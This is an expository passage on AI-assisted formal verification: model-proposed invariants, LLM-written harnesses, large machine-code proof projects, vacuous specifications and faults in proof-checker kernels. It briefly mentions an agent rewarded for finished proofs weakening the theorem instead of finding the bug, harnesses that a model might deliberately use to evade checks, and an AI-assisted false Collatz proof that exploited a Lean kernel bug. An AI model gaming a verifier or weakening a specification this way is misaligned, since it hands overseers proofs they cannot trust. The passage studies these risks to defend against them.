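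In the rare-error variant, if the model proposed "i is at least 0 and n is at most 10", the answer to the second question would be yes, because the assumption excludes n = 1,000,003. But the answer to the first question would be no, so the result would be "unknown". A contradiction such as 1 = 2 would exclude every run and make the second answer trivially yes, but the first check would reject it. If the model proposed only "i is at least 0", checking the second question could expose the bad read and disprove the specification.

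Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 SV-COMP programs averaging 52 lines. UAutomizer verified an invariant proposed by Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, for 342 of the programs, and one proposed by GPT-5.2, the strongest, for 710.

The effect on what the verifier could prove was smaller. With a 60-second limit, help from GPT-5.2 let it solve 21 programs that it couldn't solve alone. With 500 seconds, the difference shrank to one program, so the model mostly saved time on these programs.

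GPT-5.2's invariants helped more on a separate set of hard programs, none of which UAutomizer could solve alone in ten minutes. With the invariants, UAutomizer solved 24 of them, including 19 within 30 seconds. Newer models would probably do better on both sets.

Because a bad proposal can't produce a wrong result, the researchers could also ask the model for several and use whichever worked fastest. With eight proposals instead of one, the gain at 60 seconds rose from 21 programs to 25. Asking for more than eight didn't help, because the checks competed for memory and processors.

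All this depends on UAutomizer being sound. If it wrongly confirmed a false invariant, Quokka could pass a faulty program.

### Using a model to write the missing context

For large programs, deciding how much code to analyse at once is often harder than finding an invariant. Frama-C with Eva could analyse one Linux driver function precisely, but analysing the whole kernel at that precision would take too long. Analysing the function alone doesn't work well either, because Eva then has no information about which objects the rest of the kernel has set up.

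*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* presents EVIDENT, a system that uses a model to fill this gap. A bug finder first reports a possible error in a driver. The model then writes a *harness*, a small C program that creates the objects the driver needs and calls the relevant function. Eva analyses the harness together with the driver code. EVIDENT drops the warning only if the harness passes several checks and Eva proves that the reported error can't occur in it.

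A bad harness can cause Eva to miss a real error, whereas a false invariant can't make Quokka accept a faulty program. The Android bug mentioned earlier, which both a model and human reviewers overlooked, shows how. The driver rejects values above 16, copies the 64-bit value into a 32-bit variable, and then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-entry array. The number −(2<sup>32</sup> − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but it becomes 17 when cut to 32 bits, so the loop writes one entry past the end of the array.

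A model might reasonably assume that the value is between 0 and 16 and write this range into the harness. Eva would then correctly prove that the harness has no error, while the driver still has one. To prevent this, EVIDENT makes the model start each numeric input with every value its type allows, and then runs three checks:

- *Input range*: the harness must not narrow an input before calling the driver. In one case, the model allowed every value for an index and then added a test that ended the program if the index was too large.
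- *Reaching the reported place*: Eva must actually analyse the operation in the warning. One harness built an object with the wrong layout, so the analysis stopped early and naturally raised no alarm at the later operation.
- *Following the reported path*: the harness must not skip part of the route that the bug finder described. One harness left out a function, so the driver took a fallback route to the same place.

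The test set for EVIDENT was 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. With each of four models, EVIDENT removed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and kept all 40 real bugs. When the model itself decided which warnings to dismiss, every model tested dismissed some real bugs.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this job, as the comparison for GPT-5.5 shows. EVIDENT handled 142 of the 200 warnings correctly, or 71%. The methods that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate because they removed more false alarms, but they also dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs.

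EVIDENT's result is weaker than a proof about the driver. The three checks catch common mistakes in a harness, but they don't prove that it preserves every way of triggering the error, and they aren't designed to stop a model that deliberately evades them. EVIDENT kept all 40 bugs, but its miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Eva's part is a proof, though, so a reviewer who doubts a dismissed warning only has to examine the harness.

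### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied model-written proofs to ordinary software on a much larger scale. Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for such software. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that formal verification had long been too expensive for almost everyone.

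The project needed a specification for each library, but most libraries don't have a formal one. It used their fuzz tests instead, which already contain a simple specification: the program shouldn't crash on any input.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not test them all.

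For the table program, a fuzz target might read four bytes, treat them as n and run the loop. The theorem would be that the program finishes normally for all 4.3 billion values of n. It would be false for the rare-error variant.

The study covered 239 of these entry points, about two per library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check programmers write into the code).

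The proofs are about machine instructions rather than C source code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them, and nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification. But the proofs are long, totaling about 180 million lines for Rocq (a proof checker formerly called Coq), according to OpenNET. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

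Reading the proofs at one line per second, day and night, would take more than five years. Rocq checks them, so nobody has to read them. People still have to examine the theorems and the description of the machine, because Rocq can't check whether these match what the users care about.

While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Others were logic errors. If a covered input crashes a version of the software, the no-crash theorem is false for that version, so any proof must be about a repaired version. The proof doesn't protect anyone still using the old one.

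Claude also proved that one program, the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, follows its published standard, RFC 1950. This is a stronger kind of property than not crashing, because a library that rejected every input could satisfy the no-crash theorem but not the standard.

### What the 239 proofs leave out

The theorems apply to binaries for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, running on a mathematical model of Linux. The binaries include musl, a small version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different C library, glibc, which the system links in when the program starts.

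A proof for the RISC-V binary still makes errors in the x86 version less likely, because both come largely from the same source code. But it doesn't rule them out, because the compiler produces different instructions for each processor, and glibc and musl contain different code.

The proofs assume that the program has only one thread. If two parts of a program use a library at the same time, one may change a value just after the other has checked it, as in the Airbus program that tested two inputs and then divided by their sum. OpenNET also lists dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the risks that the proofs don't cover.

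The 64 MB size limit also excludes some realistic errors. For example, a 32-bit counter for the length of an input overflows only when the input reaches 4 GB. A service can enforce the limit by refusing larger files, but other programs may accept files of any size.

The most important limit is probably the choice of entry points. The theorems don't cover a function that no chosen fuzz target calls. A target that always uses a library's default settings leaves the other settings uncovered. The two-decade-old vulnerability that Google described was in code that no existing fuzz target could reach, so theorems made from those targets would not have covered it either.

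### Proofs about x86, ARM and Python

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on the x86 gap. On October 30, 2026, they released a proof in Lean, another proof checker, about a complete x86 program that includes glibc. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover such a program from when Linux starts it until it exits.

x86 with glibc is much harder than RISC-V with musl. Even a simple C program tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its main function. During startup, glibc compares two pieces of text with the function `strcmp`. On the processor that Zellic chose, this function has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

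Zellic proved that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck during glibc's startup, but the theorem restricts what it may do before that, such as what it may print. The proof assumes a particular processor model, no outside interference, and no failed requests to Linux for memory. It covers only single-threaded programs that have glibc built in. Zellic's work is closer to the machines people use, but Anthropic and Theorem have proved results about far more software.

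Google DeepMind has proved deeper properties of a single library. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the 64-bit ARM machine code of libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal. The properties include *forward secrecy*, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

The model-written proofs total about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. One agent writes the specifications under human guidance, and others write the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if it passes Lean's check against the approved specification. As in Necula's scheme, the author of a proof can't replace the statement to be proved with an easier one.

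A proof about a copy of a program gives less assurance than a proof about the program itself. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents translate functions from CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about the copy. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed a review by a second agent, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

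Lean checks the theorems, but only testing checks that the copies match the real program. Suppose a model copied the rare-error variant and left out the exception for 1,000,003. The theorem that the copy stays inside the table would still be true, and 50,000 random tests would have about a 1 in 86,000 chance of exposing the omission.

In Anthropic's study, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. On more than 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter and CPython gave the same result 99.95% of the time. The remaining differences, roughly 850, were known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

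| Project | Code the theorems are about | What they establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V binaries of 123 libraries | No crash from 239 entry points |
| Zellic and V12 | An x86 binary including glibc | Runs that reach the main function end as specified |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | ARM machine code of libsignal | Security properties of the Signal protocol |
| Andrews and Zhang | Lean copies of CPython functions | Properties of the copies |

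### When a proof attempt fails

An accepted proof has a clear meaning, but a failed attempt can have several causes. The program may contain an error, or it may be correct while the invariant is wrong or too weak. A proof may also exist that the model or the solver didn't find in the time available.

Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time:

| What they found | Cases |
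| --- | --- |
| The invariant repeated the specification, exactly or nearly | 23 |
| The invariant was true but too weak to help | 9 |
| The invariant was false | 7 |
| The specification was false, so no proof existed | 6 |
| The invariant was good, but the verifier still ran out of time | 5 |

The program violated its specification in only 6 of the 50 cases. Most of the failures came from unhelpful invariants. An invariant that just repeats the specification, for example, leaves the verifier with its original problem. The verifier can also prove some programs it failed on if it has more time. With GPT-5.2's invariants, it solved 710 programs in 500 seconds each and 761 in 1,200 seconds, but only 763 in 1,800.

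Even a failed check with concrete values doesn't necessarily mean the program is faulty. The value n = −5 disproved the invariant "i lies between 0 and n", but the program handles −5 correctly by skipping the loop.

The values may also describe a state that never occurs. For example, the proposal "i is at most 10" is true on every run of the correct program, but it fails the second check because if i were 10 and n were 50, the next pass would raise i to 11. The program never reaches that state because it limits n to 10, but the proposal doesn't include that limit. Adding "n is at most 10" fixes the proposal.

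To find out whether a failed proof has exposed a bug, someone can look for an input that leads to the bad state, such as 1,000,003 in the rare-error variant, and run the program on it. If nobody finds one, the result is still "unknown", and the program needs a better proof attempt or other evidence.

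## Whether the proved statement is the one that matters

A proof checker takes the statement as given, so it accepts a valid proof of a useless statement. A *vacuous proof* is a correct proof of a statement too weak to exclude the errors that matter. The proof that the table program stays inside its table rules out bad memory reads, but it is vacuous as evidence that `sum` is correct.

When someone calls a program "verified", there are three separate things to find out:

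- Did the checker accept the proof?
- Is the proof tied to a specification of what the program should do?
- Does that specification capture what people wanted?

Many evaluations of model-written code report only whether the checker accepted the proof, according to Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*.

### The maximum of a list

The example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where a method's postconditions follow the word `ensures`.

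In one version, a separate file contains a good definition of "maximum", but the method has no postcondition, so Dafny accepts the program without proving anything about the maximum. In another version, the method has to satisfy a condition named `MaxCorrect`, which requires only that the result is not negative. Dafny therefore accepts a method that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

It takes two conditions to pin down the right answer:

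| Postcondition | Results it allows for [5, 3, 7], out of 0, 5, 7 and 9 |
| --- | --- |
| The result is not negative | 0, 5, 7, 9 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | 7, 9 |
| The result is in the list | 5, 7 |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | 7 |

The specification also needs a precondition that the list isn't empty, since an empty list has no maximum. And if the list can contain negative numbers, "not negative" is too strong as well as too weak, because it rejects −2, the correct answer for [−2, −5].

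### How often an accepted proof refers to a specification

To measure the gap, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten attempts at each problem in three collections of programming exercises. For every program that Dafny accepted, a short script checked whether any postcondition mentioned a condition or function from the specification file.

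| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues point out that the 1.9% figure doesn't mean the other 98.1% of proofs were vacuous. The script would reject a good postcondition written directly in the method, such as "the result is twice x", because it doesn't mention the specification file. It would accept a condition that is always true if the condition had a name and the postcondition used it.

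The row for "any postcondition" is easier to interpret. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but no general claim about the program's result. Much of this is explained by the method's prompt, whose worked example has no postcondition and instead lists test cases, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied that pattern, so a different prompt might give very different figures.

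Most of the programs were probably right anyway, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the collection's basic tests. But that evidence comes from the tests, and the 99.1% figure adds little to it.

### When the proof does refer to a specification

The researchers' own system, VCG, counts a component as verified only if its proof refers to the specification. They tried it on two sets of Rust programming problems and ran the resulting programs on hidden tests.

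| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Programs with every component verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A wrong specification could explain any of these 353 failures, but so could an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The verified program could also have run out of time or memory. The study doesn't determine how many failures each cause accounts for.

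Hidden tests can also understate the problem, because a correct program passes them however weak its specification is. Vempaty and colleagues applied stricter checks, including running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs, to the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check.

### Impossible assumptions and copied bugs

A proof can be vacuous because its postcondition is weak, or because it assumes something that can't be true. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of the second kind from a benchmark that asks models to translate deliberately wrong mathematics into Lean. The wrong step was "3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51", when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One model's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the claim has no counterexample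 and the false step becomes provable.

In software, the assumption is often a precondition. Someone could prove that the rare-error variant never reads outside its table, provided that n is not 1,000,003. This theorem is true but useless to anyone who can't stop users from typing that number. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

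A model may also write the specification after reading the program, and copy the program's mistakes into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives this as one of two explanations when a faulty program passes verification; the other is that the specification is too weak. For the rare-error variant, a model might write that, after the second line, "n is at most 10, or n is 1,000,003". A verifier would confirm this because it describes the code exactly.

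### Buzzard's questions and a misstated theorem

Mathematicians have run into the same problem with proofs in Lean. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists questions to ask when somebody says that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if AI wrote the code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

By Fermat's Last Theorem, a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean definition that looks like this theorem but lets a, b, c and n be any natural numbers. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

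This version is false, so nobody can prove it, and anyone who tried would discover the mistake. Misstatements that are true but too weak are more dangerous. If the definition had covered only exponents that are multiples of 4, the statement would follow from an argument Fermat found, and Lean would accept the proof.

Experts can usually spot a mistake in a two-line formal statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom Math has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine that theorem's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the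 classification.

Buzzard considers the proof itself to be by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly. This is reasonable because the theorem says that every such group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition had dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. However, a definition so broad that it let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that mistake.

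The formal statement may also be a different theorem altogether. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the code proves the conjecture.

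Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which is how Lean checks a proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling it, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. It published a paper for human readers and a proof in Lean. Critics have since raised two complaints, neither of them about the validity of the Lean proof.

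The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the Navier-Stokes problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a carefully constructed one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had the case without a force in mind. So the proof met the written specification but missed what most experts wanted, even though a mathematician had written that specification with care and it had been public since 2000.

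Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make the other complaint in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, which is that the proofs in the paper and the Lean code differ in places. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of a result using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs m + 5. Elsewhere, both the bound and the proof method differ. They conclude that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct but gives no assurance about the paper's own argument, though they don't claim that argument is wrong.

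A smaller example of theirs shows how this can happen. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. This confirmed that the theorem is true, even though the user's proof of it was wrong.

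A mismatch between the prose and the code is a serious defect for mathematicians who want to learn from a proof. It matters less for software, where people seldom read the proof. They rely on the theorem, so they need it to match the requirement.

### Reading the specification

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls the mismatch between what a user wanted and what the contract requires the "intent-specification gap", and notes that existing ways to measure it are limited. The obvious remedy is for a person to read the specification, which works well when the specification is short and the reader knows the formal language. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team that built a benchmark of verified programs read its own specifications by hand and found about a tenth of them too weak and another sixth poorly translated.

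Human readers also found a large failure at Meta. In spring 2026 the company announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking for accuracy. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a Lean user who went through that book found none of the statements accurate.

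Reading a formal statement to check it fails when there is too much to read, or when the notation means something the reader doesn't expect. In Lean's library, for instance, the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. A definition that begins "let n be the smallest number such that..." therefore sets n to 0 if no such number exists, and a reader who doesn't know the convention won't notice. Specialists make mistakes too, and the next section describes wrong specifications in libcrux, a verified cryptography library.

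### Trying the specification on good and bad outputs

Another approach is to test the specification as if it were a program. The tester turns the postcondition into code, runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong, and checks that it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. For example, a postcondition that only requires the maximum of a list to be non-negative would accept 0 for [5, 3, 7], which shows that it is too weak. Many of the VeriContest programs underwent this check on their postconditions after passing their hidden tests.

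Such a test covers only the examples that somebody thought of. If every example list contains only positive numbers, nobody will find out that the specification rejects −2 for [−2, −5]. Some requirements are also hard to test with examples. Forward secrecy, the Signal property mentioned in the previous section, is about what an attacker can't work out, so no single output shows whether it holds.

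### Breaking the program on purpose

A tester can also change the program instead of the output. The idea comes from *mutation testing*: make a small change that introduces an error, and run the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification doesn't cover that error. Here are three changes to the table program, with the specification about indexes and a stronger one that also requires the right total:

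| Change | Index specification | Specification that also covers `sum` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit becomes `n := 11` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `sum + table[i]` becomes `sum - table[i]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `n > 10` becomes `n ≥ 10` | Accepts | Accepts |

The last change is harmless because setting n to 10 when it is already 10 has no effect. Someone has to recognise such cases, or the specification will look weaker than it is.

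Model-written conditions often do badly on this kind of test. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) had models insert conditions into correct programs and found that many of the conditions either failed on correct runs or were too weak to reject faulty versions. In a more aggressive variant, a model writes the most trivial program that meets the specification. If a sorting specification requires only that the output is in order, that program could return an empty list.

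Mutation measures how much a specification excludes, but not whether it excludes the right things. In one of Amster and colleagues' examples, a method should remove the first element of an array, but its postcondition describes removing the last one. A program that removes the last element satisfies this postcondition, and most small changes to that program would violate it, so the specification would get a high score while requiring the wrong result. Mutation also can't reveal a requirement that both the program and the specification leave out, such as what to do with an empty list. And a verifier may reject a changed program only because the change made a loop invariant in the proof false, which makes the specification look stronger than it is.

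### Restating the specification independently

Catching the array mistake requires comparing the specification with the original request. A single model given both may misread the specification as matching the request, so Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, splits the job between two models. The first translates the formal specification into plain English without access to the request. The second compares this translation with the request. In the array example, the first model wrote that the result contains all elements except the last, and the second flagged that the request was to remove the first element.

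The tool's test set had 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. In about a third of the pairs, the specification had been reworded without changing its meaning, so that a model couldn't do well merely by noticing edits. The Dafny part had 182 pairs in which the contract didn't match the request, and all 182 contracts still passed verification.

| | Mismatches caught | Correct specifications accepted |
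| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny, one model that sees both texts | 92% | 86% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 95% | 92% |
| Lean, one model that sees both texts | 96% | about 70% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 88% | 87% |

The single model in this comparison had the same hints about harmless rewording as claimcheck. On Dafny, claimcheck raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer mismatches, though it still missed about 10 of the 182. On Lean, its main benefit was fewer false alarms, and it missed nearly three times as many mismatches as the single model. Hiding the request from the first model seems to matter, since the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer mismatches when that model could see it.

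The advantage may not last as models improve. In a version where the second model also saw the formal text, the strongest model tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about equally well with a single call. The examples were also single contracts and theorems, far shorter than the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

Two models can make the same mistake here, just as both can wrongly call a program safe. *FCP* (2026) reports correlated errors among models that write formal specifications, and in its hardware study only 45% of the well-formed specifications matched the reference interpretation. If a request is ambiguous and both models misread it in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the error. The user who made the request can settle what it means, so the plain-English version may be most useful when the tool shows it to them.

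### Can intent be verified?

None of these remedies proves that a specification is right, and there is a simple argument that nothing can. A proof relates one exact statement to another. To prove that a specification matches someone's intent, we would have to write the intent down exactly. That would be another specification, and we could ask whether it matches the intent too.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who argued against formal program verification in a well-known 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, make a similar case from the history of mathematics in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0.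 Euler had assumed solids without holes or cavities and had no formal way to exclude the others. Mathematicians needed about another century of counterexamples and debate to settle the definition.

A text may refer to "the smallest number such that...", and translating it faithfully requires determining whether such a number exists. Bastounis and colleagues show that no procedure can determine this for every text, not even one that could solve the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't rule out determining it for particular texts.

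The argument about intent is correct, but some specifications are less doubtful than others. "The program never reads outside its memory" is short, nearly everyone agrees that they want it, and it means much the same from one C program to the next. Once experts have written a formal version, thousands of projects can use it, and each project is another chance to notice a mistake in it. In the table program, `table[10]` is an error whatever the programmer intended. Similarly, Airbus didn't have to settle any deep question about definitions to rule out division by zero. DeMillo and Lipton predict that for truly interesting theorems, the cycle of refining definitions will never end with definitions known to be free of problems, but that may be true only at the frontier of mathematics.

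Even a short property, such as "the program never reads outside its memory", leaves some choices unstated. A program may keep many customers' records in one large block of memory and show one customer another's record without reading outside the block. Whether that breaks the rule depends on what counts as "its memory". A specification that treats the block as one object would allow it.

Properties specific to one program involve more choices. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, its developers have to decide whether they care about memory safety, the order in which items leave the queue, or a guarantee that no part of the program can block the others. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations count as a single step. People can reasonably disagree about these choices, and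 a proof of memory safety may be of little use to a team that needed items to come out in order.

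## What a proof takes on trust

A proof can have the right specification and still be wrong about the program that people run. The proof about the table program covers seven lines of source code, but the computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from those lines, in memory that other software manages. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold for the running program.

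One part of the trusted base is the *kernel*, the core of a proof checker, which decides whether each step of a proof follows the rules. (It is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.) The other layers lie between the proof and the machine:

| Layer | What the proof takes for granted | How an error could get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel of the proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a "proof" that the rare-error variant is safe |
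| Translation into the checker's language | The translated program behaves like the original | The translation leaves out the exception for 1,000,003 |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | `i < n` becomes `i ≤ n`, so the loop reads `table[10]` |
| Runtime, the support code that a language adds to its programs | The program gets the memory it asks for | The table gets room for only nine entries |
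| Operating system | Nothing else changes the program's memory | Another program raises n after the limit |
| Hardware model | The processor and memory behave as described | A memory fault changes one bit and turns i = 2 into i = 1,026 |

Not every proof relies on every layer. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries, for example, rely on a description of the processor and of Linux, but not on a compiler.

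### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted it, but the proof was invalid and exploited a fault in Lean's kernel.

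Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault as issue #14576. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour. The team described the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory, in an account that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

A kernel that accepts a proof of one contradiction will also accept a proof of any other statement. Suppose it accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 1,000,002 gives 0 = 1,000,002, so reading `table[1000002]` is the same as reading `table[0]`, which is inside the table. The same argument works for every other index, so the rare-error variant can be "proved" safe.

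The fault was in how the kernel handles some definitions of data types. In Lean, a user can define a type by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for example, might be a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested* because trees appear inside another type, the list. To process a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. A type can have a *phantom parameter*, which its definition names but never uses in the data. The auxiliary type omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked what the user supplied for them, and Kumar's proof had an invalid expression there.

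Someone writing ordinary Lean code would not have run into this, because Lean's front end checks a definition before passing it to the kernel and catches the invalid expression. The proof bypassed the front end by using a *metaprogram*, a program that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

A smaller kernel has fewer places for such faults. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof checker, is about 500 lines long and doesn't process nested types. HOL Light's users build complicated types out of simpler ones outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't create a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles such types itself and evaluates recursive functions. After the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed this difference in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He was careful not to gloat, since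 people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

### How much a second checker helps

Another defence is to check the proof with several kernels. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argued for this before the recent faults came to light. Lean has a good set of tests, but soundness bugs tend to be in places that developers never thought to test. The paper therefore presented a second kernel, lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Chris Bailey wrote a third, nanoda, in Rust.

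A false proof gets past several checkers only if it exploits a fault in each. Kumar's proof exploited two unrelated faults, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version failed to check one detail of expressions that pick a single field out of a record. Kumar's proof put an expression of this kind in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and a fix was out a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

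lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel, because its developers had ported this part of the code from it. A port copies the mistakes along with everything else. But separately written code isn't always safer, as the August release notes from Lean (2026) show:

| Fault behind the false proof | Did nanoda have it? | Did lean4lean have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The kernel skipped a parameter of nested types | No | Yes |
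| The kernel misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | Yes | Probably not |
| The kernel drew wrong conclusions from earlier equality tests | No | Not reported |
| A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | No | Not reported |

The third fault came from an attempt to save time. When the kernel had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it recorded that A equals C without testing it. This inference is correct in mathematics, but the kernel's test misses some true equalities, so its result for A and C depended on which equalities it had already tested. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fault with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then turned it into two different proofs of a contradiction, both of which nanoda rejects.

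The second fault shows that people who write kernels separately can make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli had the same worry about separately written flight software. A second checker can't make the official kernel's result worse, since a proof has to pass both, but nobody has measured how independent the two checkers' faults are.

A kernel also depends on its compiler, runtime and libraries. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could push this counter past its maximum, corrupt the kernel's memory and produce a false theorem. Lean's portable Linux releases also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. That version gives wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version of GMP, and by default its kernel refuses numbers that take up more than 128 MB.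 Verifiers for neural networks can also give wrong results, because of rounding.

### When someone is looking for a fault

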